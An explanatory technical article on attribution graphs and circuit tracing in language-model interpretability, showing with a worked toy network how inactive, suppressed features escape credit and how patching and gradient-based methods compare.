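# Inactive Features as a Blind Spot of Attribution Graphs and Circuit Tracing

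## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computed one output from one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, patterns detected inside the model, and the words the model was likely to produce next. Each edge is an arrow from one node to another, with a number that measures the first node's direct contribution to the second. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, call building and testing these graphs circuit tracing.

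*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then, together with a contribution from the word "capital", to Austin. Another ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model seems to have both worked out the intermediate step and used a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas patterns in the model itself, the Texas patterns weakened and the model named other state capitals. An attribution graph contains only patterns that were active on the prompt, so it misses any part of the explanation that depends on an inactive one.

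### Features and thresholds

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Layers update these numbers one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position using artificial neurons.

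Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Circuit tracing instead uses features, which are learned directions in the model's internal activations. Each feature responds to some recognisable pattern, such as mentions of Texas, and is inactive on most inputs.

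To find features, researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. The transcoder is much wider than the MLP, and each of its units is a feature. Training minimises both the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output and a penalty on feature activity. The penalty makes the features sparse.

Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the output when it is on. The match between the encoder vector and the residual stream (their dot product) is the feature's pre-activation, h, and it can be negative. The activation, a, then depends on a threshold θ:

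a = h if h > θ, and a = 0 otherwise.

At any token position, nearly all features are inactive (a = 0). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper that Anthropic published alongside the Haiku study, describes a transcoder with 30 million features trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 235 of these were active per token, or about one in 128,000. For a small 18-layer research model, the researchers trained 10 million features, with 88 active. They aimed for counts in the low hundreds because early trials had given interpretable graphs in that range. Sparsity is also a practical requirement, since a person can inspect a few hundred features on a prompt but not 30 million.

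Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. The two produce different graphs when a model amplifies the same signal repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also set off a loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph does not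 show this loop, so it misdescribes the mechanism if the real model contains it.

### A stand-in for the model

A replacement model is a copy of the original model in which the transcoder's features replace the MLP layers and the attention layers stay the same. The copy is rough, and small errors at each layer compound over later layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these prompts to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

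For tracing, they therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add a constant error term equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. Attention patterns describe how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms and frozen values are specific to it.

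Attention patterns and normalisation are nonlinear, so doubling an input to them does not double its effect. Freezing both, which means holding them constant, is a deliberate choice that makes every path from one feature to another linear. One feature's contribution to another's pre-activation can then be calculated exactly, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature.

Attribution graphs do not explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits all of the interesting computation, in which the model attends to "Sally" because that word follows an earlier "Aunt" and the current word is also "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the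 year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(B)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | One token of the prompt, as the model first encodes it | No | Yes |
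| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

Error nodes have effects, but their causes can't be traced and they have no interpretation. Sometimes they dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its origin. Graphs usually include output nodes only for the most likely next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes as many as needed to cover 95% of the model's next-token probability, up to ten.

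The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two. That weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes go straight along the residual stream, and their weight is the same on every prompt; researchers call these prompt-independent values global weights. Other routes pass through attention, and their weight depends on the frozen pattern. For token and error nodes, which have no activation of their own, the formula uses the node's whole vector instead.

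Adding up everything that arrives at a feature gives its pre-activation:

h(t) = sum of A(s→t) over all sources s,

plus a constant if the transcoder has a bias term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has a threshold of 1. A Dallas feature with activation 5 and weight 0.6 contributes 3.0, a feature for U.S. states with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.5. The pre-activation is 3.3, which is above the threshold, so the Texas feature is active at 3.3 and the three edges account for all of it.

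Edges can be negative. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the basketball features raised the score of "basketball" and lowered the score of "football", so the graph contains a negative edge to the "football" output.

An edge gives the amount by which the source directly moved the target's pre-activation on this prompt, with attention held fixed. It excludes any effect the source had on where the model attended, and effects that travel through a third feature, which appear as paths of several edges. Removing the source can lower the target's activation by a different amount, because the edges divide up the pre-activation linearly and the threshold is applied afterwards. In the invented example, removing the Dallas feature leaves the Texas feature with a pre-activation of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so its activation drops from 3.3 to zero even though the edge is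 only 3.0.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers cut the graph down before they read it. The cut depends on each node's influence, its share of the output's attribution summed over all paths in the graph. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting table of weights, the strength of all paths between any two nodes is

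M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

with I the identity matrix, where M covers paths of one step, M² paths of two, and so on. A node's influence is then the strength of its paths to the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output. Because the calculation uses absolute values, an edge that pushes its target down counts for as much as one that pushes it up.

With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes that hold about 80% of the influence, then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by about 500. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, and a 95% cutoff would have left 236. A researcher then groups features with similar roles into "supernodes", such as one for everything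 to do with Texas, and draws the simplified diagram that usually appears in print.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features capture. Completeness is the influence-weighted share of incoming edges that start at features or tokens and not at error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, and measures the share of end-to-end influence on the output that starts at the prompt and not at error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best design had 360 active features and scored 0.90 on completeness and 0.62 on replacement, so 38% of the end-to-end influence still came from error nodes, which have no interpretation.

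### Testing a graph

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the real model, which may reach the same activations by a different route. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to a replacement value, while injection turns on a feature that was inactive on the prompt, at a chosen strength. In both cases, researchers then recompute the output. Older patching methods copy activations from one run into another, so they need a reference run, which is a second run on another input or with altered activations that researchers compare with the first. An attribution graph does not need a reference run.

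Tests partly support the graphs. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

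### Where the method came from

The core of the method comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed that one transcoder feature's contribution to another at the same token position is the product of two factors. The first is the source feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector, which is the same for every prompt. To trace a circuit, they started from one feature, kept its strongest contributors, and repeated the step on each of those. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The two Anthropic papers of March 2025 added cross-layer features, error nodes and pruning of the graph as a whole, and applied the method to a commercial model.

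In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source tools developed by participants in its fellowship programme with the research group Decode (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of every token, error node and non-zero feature. The first release included worked examples on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and anyone could build graphs in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), counted more than 7,000 graphs generated there and described independent implementations at the research organisations EleutherAI and Goodfire. The review describes a graph as an "execution trace" of one prompt, which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds in general.

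By 2026, researchers had extended the method to other models and uses. Hanna and Ameisen traced five Qwen-3 models, of up to 14 billion parameters, and found features for a word the model had not yet written, such as "accountant", that helped it choose "an" over "a". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to a model that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to study probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

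Reading the graphs is still the slow part, and fully annotating one takes a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to do the grouping for 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia snippets. A second model picked ten for human review, and the researchers judged two of those interesting.

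## Why does a feature that did not fire get no credit?

Every edge in an attribution graph has the weight A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), the activation of the source times the linear weight from source to target. If the source did not fire, a(s) is zero, so the edge is zero however large w(s→t) is. On any prompt where neither fires, a feature with a weight of −50 to the output and a feature with no connection to the output both get an edge of 0.

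Inactive targets are missing from the graph for a different reason. The formula multiplies only by the source's activation, so an edge from an active source to an inactive target would usually have a non-zero value. The tracing algorithm never computes that value because it calculates incoming edges only for candidate outputs and active features. The graph therefore has no node for an inactive target.

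Silent targets are therefore missing only because of how the graph's nodes are chosen, and a researcher can add back any they suspect matter. A silent source's outgoing edges are zero by arithmetic, so a researcher can make one non-zero only by using a number from outside the run.

### A network with three units

Both losses appear in a network small enough to write out in full. Suppose the network decides whether to answer a question about a person. Feature K means "name recognised", feature D means "decline to answer", and O is the score of the answer. A higher score makes the network more likely to give the answer.

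D = max(0, 4 − 5K)

O = 3 − 2D

D is on by default and lowers the answer's score. K switches D off but has no direct weight to O, so it can affect the answer only through D. The constants 4 and 3 stand for contributions from a token present in every prompt, and D's threshold is zero.

| | Known name (K = 1) | Unknown name (K = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activation of D | −1 | 4 |
| Activation of D | 0 | 4 |
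| Score of the answer, O | 3 | −5 |
| Edges in the graph | token→O: 3 | token→D: 4; D→O: −8; token→O: 3 |

Recognising the name changes the answer's score by 8 points. In the graph for the known name, though, the only edge into O comes from the token and accounts for the whole score of 3. K is active and has a node, but its only outgoing weight leads to D, which is inactive and so has no node. K has no path to O, so its influence is zero and pruning removes it. A researcher reading the pruned graph would conclude that the network answers by default, when it declines by default.

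The graph for the unknown name does contain D. The token contributes 4 to D, and D contributes 4 × −2 = −8 to the answer, which lowers the score from 3 to −5. This correctly describes how the network came to decline, but it omits that D was on because the network had not recognised the name. K is inactive, so its edge to D is 0 × −5 = 0, and the token's contribution of 4 accounts for all of D's activation.

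Neither graph contains a mistake, since the incoming edges of every node add up exactly to its value. Both graphs also have no error nodes, so they get a perfect completeness score, which measures how much of the computation starts at features or tokens. A high score is therefore no evidence that silent features did not matter. The edges divide up a sum from one run, while the 8 points are a difference between two runs.

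### Would an ablation catch it?

Ablating K in the network itself would reveal its role, because D would rise to 4 and O would fall to −5. The local replacement model, the corrected stand-in that researchers build for each prompt, would behave the same way, since it still contains every silent feature and its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues note that it can respond to a perturbation by activating features that were off at baseline. Only the graph leaves out the silent features, but researchers use it to decide what to ablate, and K is not in the pruned version.

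The published checks on attribution graphs are also poorly suited to finding such cases. Ameisen and colleagues ran an ablation test on 20 prompts and found relatively few pairs of features with a large ablation effect and little influence in the graph. But they divided each effect by the target's original activation, which is impossible when that activation is zero, so the test cannot count a target like D, which activates only when K is ablated. They also compared each feature's influence on the output with the change in the model's output after an ablation. K would stand out in this comparison, because ablating it changes the output a lot even though it has no influence in the graph. However, they summarise the result as an average correlation, which does not show how many features behave like K.

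The result also depends on how the researcher ablates K. In constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer for testing edges, the researcher changes one feature's contribution and holds the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers at values computed in advance. If D lies inside that range, ablating K leaves D's contribution at zero and O at 3, so K seems to do nothing. In iterative patching, the researcher recomputes the features layer by layer, so D fires and O falls to −5. Ameisen and colleagues use iterative patching less because it lets errors build up from layer to layer, but it is the default in the *circuit-tracer* library.

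### Inhibition that stops short of silence

Attribution graphs can show inhibition. The Michael Jordan graph has a negative edge to "football" because "football" was still likely enough to get an output node. An active inhibitor of an active target always gets a negative edge, although pruning may later remove it. The graph misses the inhibition when the inhibitor turns its target off completely. Letting K take values between 0 and 1, as if the network half-recognised a name, shows what happens before the target reaches that point.

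| K | D | Edge K→D | Edge D→O | O | Drop in O if K is ablated | K's influence on O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −1 | 2 | 7 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | 3 | 8 | 0% |

The last column uses pruning's influence calculation, which ignores signs. At K = 0.5, K supplies 2.5 of the 6.5 points of weight arriving at D, and D supplies 3 of the 6 arriving at O, so K's influence is 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.19.

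From the first row to the last, the effect of ablating K grows while K's influence in the graph shrinks. At K = 0.8, D stops firing and the path disappears. The graph therefore understates an inhibitor's effect even before the target is fully off, and increasingly so as the inhibition gets stronger. In a real model's graph, with hundreds of other nodes, a strong inhibitor of a barely active feature could easily fall below the pruning cutoff.

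### Adding the silent feature by hand

A researcher who suspects that D matters can add it to the graph for the known name as an extra target. The calculation is the same as for any active feature. It needs D's encoder vector and the frozen attention patterns, and it takes one backward pass through the model. D's activation does not come into it. The result is two edges:

token→D: +4

K→D: 1 × −5 = −5

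They add up to D's pre-activation of −1. The graph now shows that something was pushing D toward firing and that K more than cancelled it.

The pre-activation alone would not have revealed this. Suppose that a feature for recipes is also at −1, because it received one weak negative contribution and no positive ones. Both features fall short of firing by the same margin, but only D would have fired if K had been absent. Almost all inactive features are like the one for recipes, inactive because they are irrelevant to the prompt. The split is less tidy in a real model, where a feature can have hundreds of incoming edges, some of them from error nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the split also omits any suppression that works by changing where the model attends.

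D's outgoing edge is still 0 × −2 = 0. K now has a path to D, but the path goes no further, so D has no influence on the output and default pruning would delete it again unless the researcher exempted it. To connect D to the answer, the researcher has to supply the activation D would have had in some other situation and measure the difference:

credit = (actual activation − counterfactual activation) × weight = (0 − 4) × (−2) = +8

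This recovers the 8 points. The value of 4 can come from a run with K = 0, or from removing K's −5 from D's pre-activation. Either way, the researcher chooses the comparison, and the credit depends on that choice. If the researcher compares the known name with a half-familiar one for which K = 0.6, D would have been 1, so its inactivity gets only 2 points.

Multiplying along the path overstates K's effect on O. K's contribution to D is −5 and D's weight to O is −2, which gives +10 instead of the correct +8. Removing K raises D's pre-activation by 5, from −1 to 4, but the first point of that increase only brings D up to its threshold and does not affect the output.

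Adding one inactive feature to the graph takes little compute, but adding all of them is impractical. With the largest Haiku transcoder, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and 300 million inactive ones, counting each feature once per position. Computing incoming edges for every inactive feature would take about 128,000 times as many backward passes as for the active ones, and most of the new nodes would be like the one for recipes. The researcher needs to pick out D, either from a second prompt on which it fires or through a search.

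### Reading the weights directly

The weight of −5 from K to D doesn't depend on the prompt, but it is hard to identify inhibition from the network's global weights alone because, as Ameisen and colleagues found, they contain interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together and so seem never to affect each other. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer research model and checked which pairs fired together over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that never fired together.

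To filter out interference, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together:

filtered weight = w(s→t) × average of [a(s) × a(t)] / average of a(t)

where the averages run over a large body of text. The filter works well for excitation. For a "say a game name" feature, many more of the top-ranked connections made sense after filtering. But if every name is either known or unknown, K and D never fire together. When K is 1, D is 0, and when K is 0, D is 4. The product of their activations is zero on every prompt, and the filter turns the weight of −5 into 0.

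A perfect inhibitor therefore has the same statistics as interference. Ameisen and colleagues note that a strong negative weight may be the reason two features never fire together, so filters of this kind will miss inhibitory weights where one feature consistently prevents another from activating. Unfiltered weights keep the inhibition, but it is hard to distinguish from the interference. One way around this is to look only at features that fire on a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition and found most of the unfiltered connections interpretable, but the approach requires knowing the right set of prompts beforehand.

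### Three other reasons a cause can be missing

There are four possible reasons why an attribution graph seems to lack the real cause of an output. One is that the relevant feature did not fire, and each of the other three calls for a different response.

The cause may have been active but pruned from the graph. This is the easiest case to check, because the researcher can raise the cutoff and see whether the feature appears. On one acronym prompt, raising the cutoff from 80% to 95% increased the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. Active features can also be missing on long prompts, because their number grows with the length of the text and *circuit-tracer* includes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default. In that case the researcher has to raise the limit. Neither change restores D, which was never in the full graph. K was active and pruning removed it, but its influence is zero, so it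 ranks last and no cutoff below 100% restores it. With no pruning, K would appear as a node with no path to the output, which might look like confirmation that it was irrelevant.

The cause may also be missing from the dictionary, the set of features that the transcoder learned. If the model uses a concept that no feature represents, that concept's contribution ends up in an error node. Unlike an inactive feature, an error node appears in the graph, so a researcher who sees a large one feeding the output knows that something is unexplained.

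Gaps in the dictionary can also make a feature's inactivity misleading. In feature absorption, a specific feature covers some of the cases a general feature should fire on, and the general feature stays off in those cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. It would be inactive on New York because another feature covers that city, not necessarily because anything in the model suppressed it. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using the concept, since a neighbouring feature may have represented it.

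Finally, the cause may have acted through attention. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had minimal influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover effects on attention. It splits each attention score, the number that determines how strongly one position draws on another, into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

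The extension explains Haiku's output on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the original graph showed only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". Some of the attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, matched the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for such names from what those heads could match at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Neuronpedia now offers graphs that also trace attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

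Tracing attention still gives no credit to inactive features. Each term in the split of an attention score is the product of two feature activations, so an inactive feature at either position contributes zero. Positions also compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one word because another scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at the other positions, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

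### Can users of current tools add silent features?

Ameisen and colleagues stated this limitation when they introduced the method. They write that sparsity makes the graphs small enough to study but relies on the assumption "that only active features are involved in the mechanism". Their counterexample is a circuit in Haiku where features for known people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes something up requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off, and by default the graph does not contain them.

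The researchers can add silent features to a graph when they have a hypothesis about which ones matter. They see needing a hypothesis as a real drawback, because much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that a researcher can start without one. They describe choosing among tens of millions of silent features as an unsolved problem, and call the ones worth finding "counterfactually active", meaning that they would have fired if something relevant had been different.

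The public tools do not yet account for inactive features. The November 2025 paper on *circuit-tracer* lists attention and error nodes as the limitations of these graphs, and it proposes extensions involving individual neurons and attention patterns. The documentation packaged with version 0.5.0, which was uploaded from a fork of the project, lists no option for adding a silent feature.

Users have more control over outputs. By default, the library builds output nodes only for the most likely next tokens, so a reply that the model successfully suppressed is missing from the graph, as D is. But the user can choose the target, either a specific token or the difference between two. Tracing from the difference between the answer and "I", as the first word of "I don't know", would include features that affect the refusal, even if the refusal had become very unlikely. Features that did not fire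 would still be absent.

The library's intervention function partly solves the problem. It can set any feature at any position to any value, on any input, without first building a graph, and it returns the other features' new activations and the new output. A user who suspects D can switch it on and see how the answer's score changes, or ablate K and check whether D fires. The documented method on the Neuronpedia website needs no code, but it starts with pinning a node in the graph, and an inactive feature has no node there.

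Researchers who write the extra backward pass themselves can still use the standard interface to study the result. Lin (2025) announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia accepts graphs from any library or method if the file follows its format.

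## Do other tracing methods share the problem?

Other tracing methods share the problem to different degrees. Methods that use a single run can't credit a feature that was inactive in it, but methods that compare two runs can if the feature was active in one of them. Faster methods estimate this comparison from gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each part of the model. They often credit the inactive feature but not whatever suppressed it.

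The three-unit network from the last section illustrates these differences with numbers. When it recognises a name (K = 1), the "decline to answer" feature, D = max(0, 4 − 5K), falls from 4 to 0, and the score of the answer, O = 3 − 2D, rises from −5 to 3. K affects the score only through D, so resetting either one to its value for an unknown name lowers the score by 8. The table shows how many points each method credits to K and D when the name is known.

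| Method | Comparison | Credit to K | Credit to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-logit attribution | None | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching | Unknown name | 8 | 8 |
| Activation patching | Another known name | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | Zero | 8 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the known name | Unknown name | 0 | 8 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the unknown name | Unknown name | 10 | 8 |
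| Integrated gradients | Unknown name | 8 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Unknown name | 8 | 8 |

### Direct-logit attribution

A language model adds its layers' outputs to the residual stream, and a final linear map turns the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Direct-logit attribution splits one token's logit among the parts of the model that added to the stream. The researcher runs the model once, freezes the final normalisation so everything after the last layer is linear, and takes the dot product of each part's output with the final map's vector for that token.

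For the known name, direct-logit attribution gives 3 points to the token that is present in every prompt and none to D. For the unknown name, it gives 3 to the token and −8 to D. K gets no credit on either prompt because it has no direct weight to the output. The method therefore misses more than an attribution graph does. When the network half-recognises a name (K = 0.5), D is still partly on, so the graph contains the path from K through D, but direct-logit attribution still leaves K out.

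A researcher can also subtract the results for one prompt from those for the other. D contributes 0 on the known name and −8 on the unknown one, so the difference attributes 8 points to D but still none to K.

Researchers often apply the method to whole attention heads or MLP layers, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. This hides the problem but doesn't solve it. If D is one neuron among thousands in a layer, the layer still contributes something on the known name, but we can't tell from the size of that contribution that it would have been 8 points lower with D on.

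### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved value, and measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the difference between the two landmarks.

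In the small network, patching D means running it on the known name and replacing D's activation of 0 with 4, its value for the unknown name. The score falls from 3 to −5, so patching attributes an 8-point drop to D even though D was inactive. Patching K gives the same result, because D then rises to 4. The run on the unknown name is needed because a single run doesn't show what D's activation would have been otherwise.

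Replacing an inactive feature's value fails when the replacement is also zero. Zero ablation can't change D on the known name because D is already zero there. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn features by reconstructing a model's activations at one point. Zero-ablating a feature subtracts its activation, so the average edit at the last token position is zero exactly when the feature never fires there.

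Patching also fails when the feature is inactive on the second prompt too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that treat them alike, such as any that handle political leaders in general. If both names are known, D is zero in both runs, and patching gives both K and D a credit of 0.

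Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a dataset, so the result depends on the dataset. If half the names in the dataset are unknown, D averages 2 and mean ablation attributes 4 of the 8 points to it. Transcoder features are active so rarely in general text that replacing an inactive one with its mean over such text is almost the same as leaving it inactive.

### Why the direction matters

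Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the altered one corrupted. They can copy corrupted activations into the clean run (noising, in Heimersheim and Nanda's terms) or clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising). Noising tests whether a component was necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

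Both directions give 8 points in the small network, but their results differ once D has two suppressors, like the "can't answer" features in Haiku. Let L mean "the question is answerable", and let D = max(0, 4 − 5K − 5L). K and L are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The scores are still 3 and −5.

| Component patched | Change in O, corrupted into clean | Change in O, clean into corrupted |
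| --- | --- | --- |
| K | 0 | +8 |
| L | 0 | +8 |
| D | −8 | +8 |

Either K or L alone can keep D off. Removing only one from the clean run leaves D off, so noising assigns both an effect of zero. Restoring either one in the corrupted run switches D off, so denoising finds both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this structure as an OR gate.

The opposite happens when the answer needs two features to be silent. Suppose a second decline feature, E, behaves just like D, so O = 3 − 2D − 2E. O is then 3 for the known name and −13 for the unknown one. Suppose also that the researcher records only whether the network answers, which it does when O is above zero. Switching D on in the clean run lowers O to −5 and stops the answer, so noising finds D. Switching D off in the corrupted run raises O only to −5, and the network still declines, so denoising misses D. This is an AND gate, because the network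 answers only if D and E are both off.

For a silent feature, denoising and noising also test different things. Denoising turns D off on the unknown name, where it was on. This is an ordinary ablation, and it shows that D was blocking the answer there. Only noising tests whether D's silence mattered on the known name. It does so by turning D on while K is also on, a state the network may never reach without intervention.

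Some components do little until another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that take over when a researcher disrupts the head that normally does the job. Earlier work they cite found that backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Noising the main head would then show only about 30% of its effect, so the head would look less important than it is.

### Path patching

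Activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it doesn't show which route an effect took. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

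Path patching measures how one attention head affects a chosen receiver, such as another head or the final residual stream. Researchers record the model's activations on the original prompt and on a second prompt. They then rerun the original prompt with the head set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and save what the receiver would have computed. Finally, they run the original prompt again with the receiver set to this saved value and measure the output. The result excludes every route from the head to the receiver that passes through another attention head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the technique as a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model matter.

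In the small network, the result of path patching depends on what the researcher freezes. If K is an attention head and D is an MLP neuron, the GPT-2 procedure freezes attention heads but recalculates MLPs, so D rises to 4. All 8 points then count as K's "direct" effect on the output, even though the effect passed through D, which was inactive on the original prompt. If the researcher also freezes D at zero, K's direct effect is 0. Patching only the path from K to D then produces the 8 points and identifies D as the intermediate step. Path patching can therefore reconstruct the whole chain, but only if the researcher already treats D as a separate component.

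### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP**, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching, which they credit to Nanda in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (value on the reference run − value on the prompt) × gradient of the output on the prompt

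The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the component changes slightly. It works well when the output depends roughly linearly on the component, but a threshold makes that relationship nonlinear.

When the prompt is the known name, K's gradient is the product of the slopes along its path: −5 into D, D's own slope, and −2 into O. D is off, so its slope and K's gradient are both 0. Lowering K from 1 to 0.99 raises D's pre-activation from −1 to −0.95, still below the threshold, so the output does not change. K's estimated effect is therefore 0, but its true effect is 8 points.

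When the prompt is the unknown name, D is on and its slope is 1. K's gradient is −5 × 1 × −2 = 10, so the estimate is 10. This is 2 points too high because D turns off when K reaches 0.8.

D gets the correct 8 points from either prompt, because its activation differs by 4 between the runs and its weight to the output is −2 whether or not it fires. This depends on treating D's activation as the component. If the researcher uses D's pre-activation instead, the estimate on the known name is multiplied by D's slope of 0, and D also gets nothing. Kramár and colleagues use neurons' activations for this reason. Using activations doesn't change the result of a real intervention, but it makes the output more nearly linear in the component.

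Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that multiplying a gradient by an input implicitly compares the input with zero. An edge weight in an attribution graph, a(s) × w(s→t), is such a product, with w(s→t) as the gradient. The graph therefore compares each source's activation with zero, and for an inactive feature the difference is zero.

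#### What AtP* repairs

Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first, which also affects K, is that the component feeds a function that is flat on the prompt but not on the reference run. The second is cancellation, where a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, so a small error in one can reduce the estimate to nearly zero.

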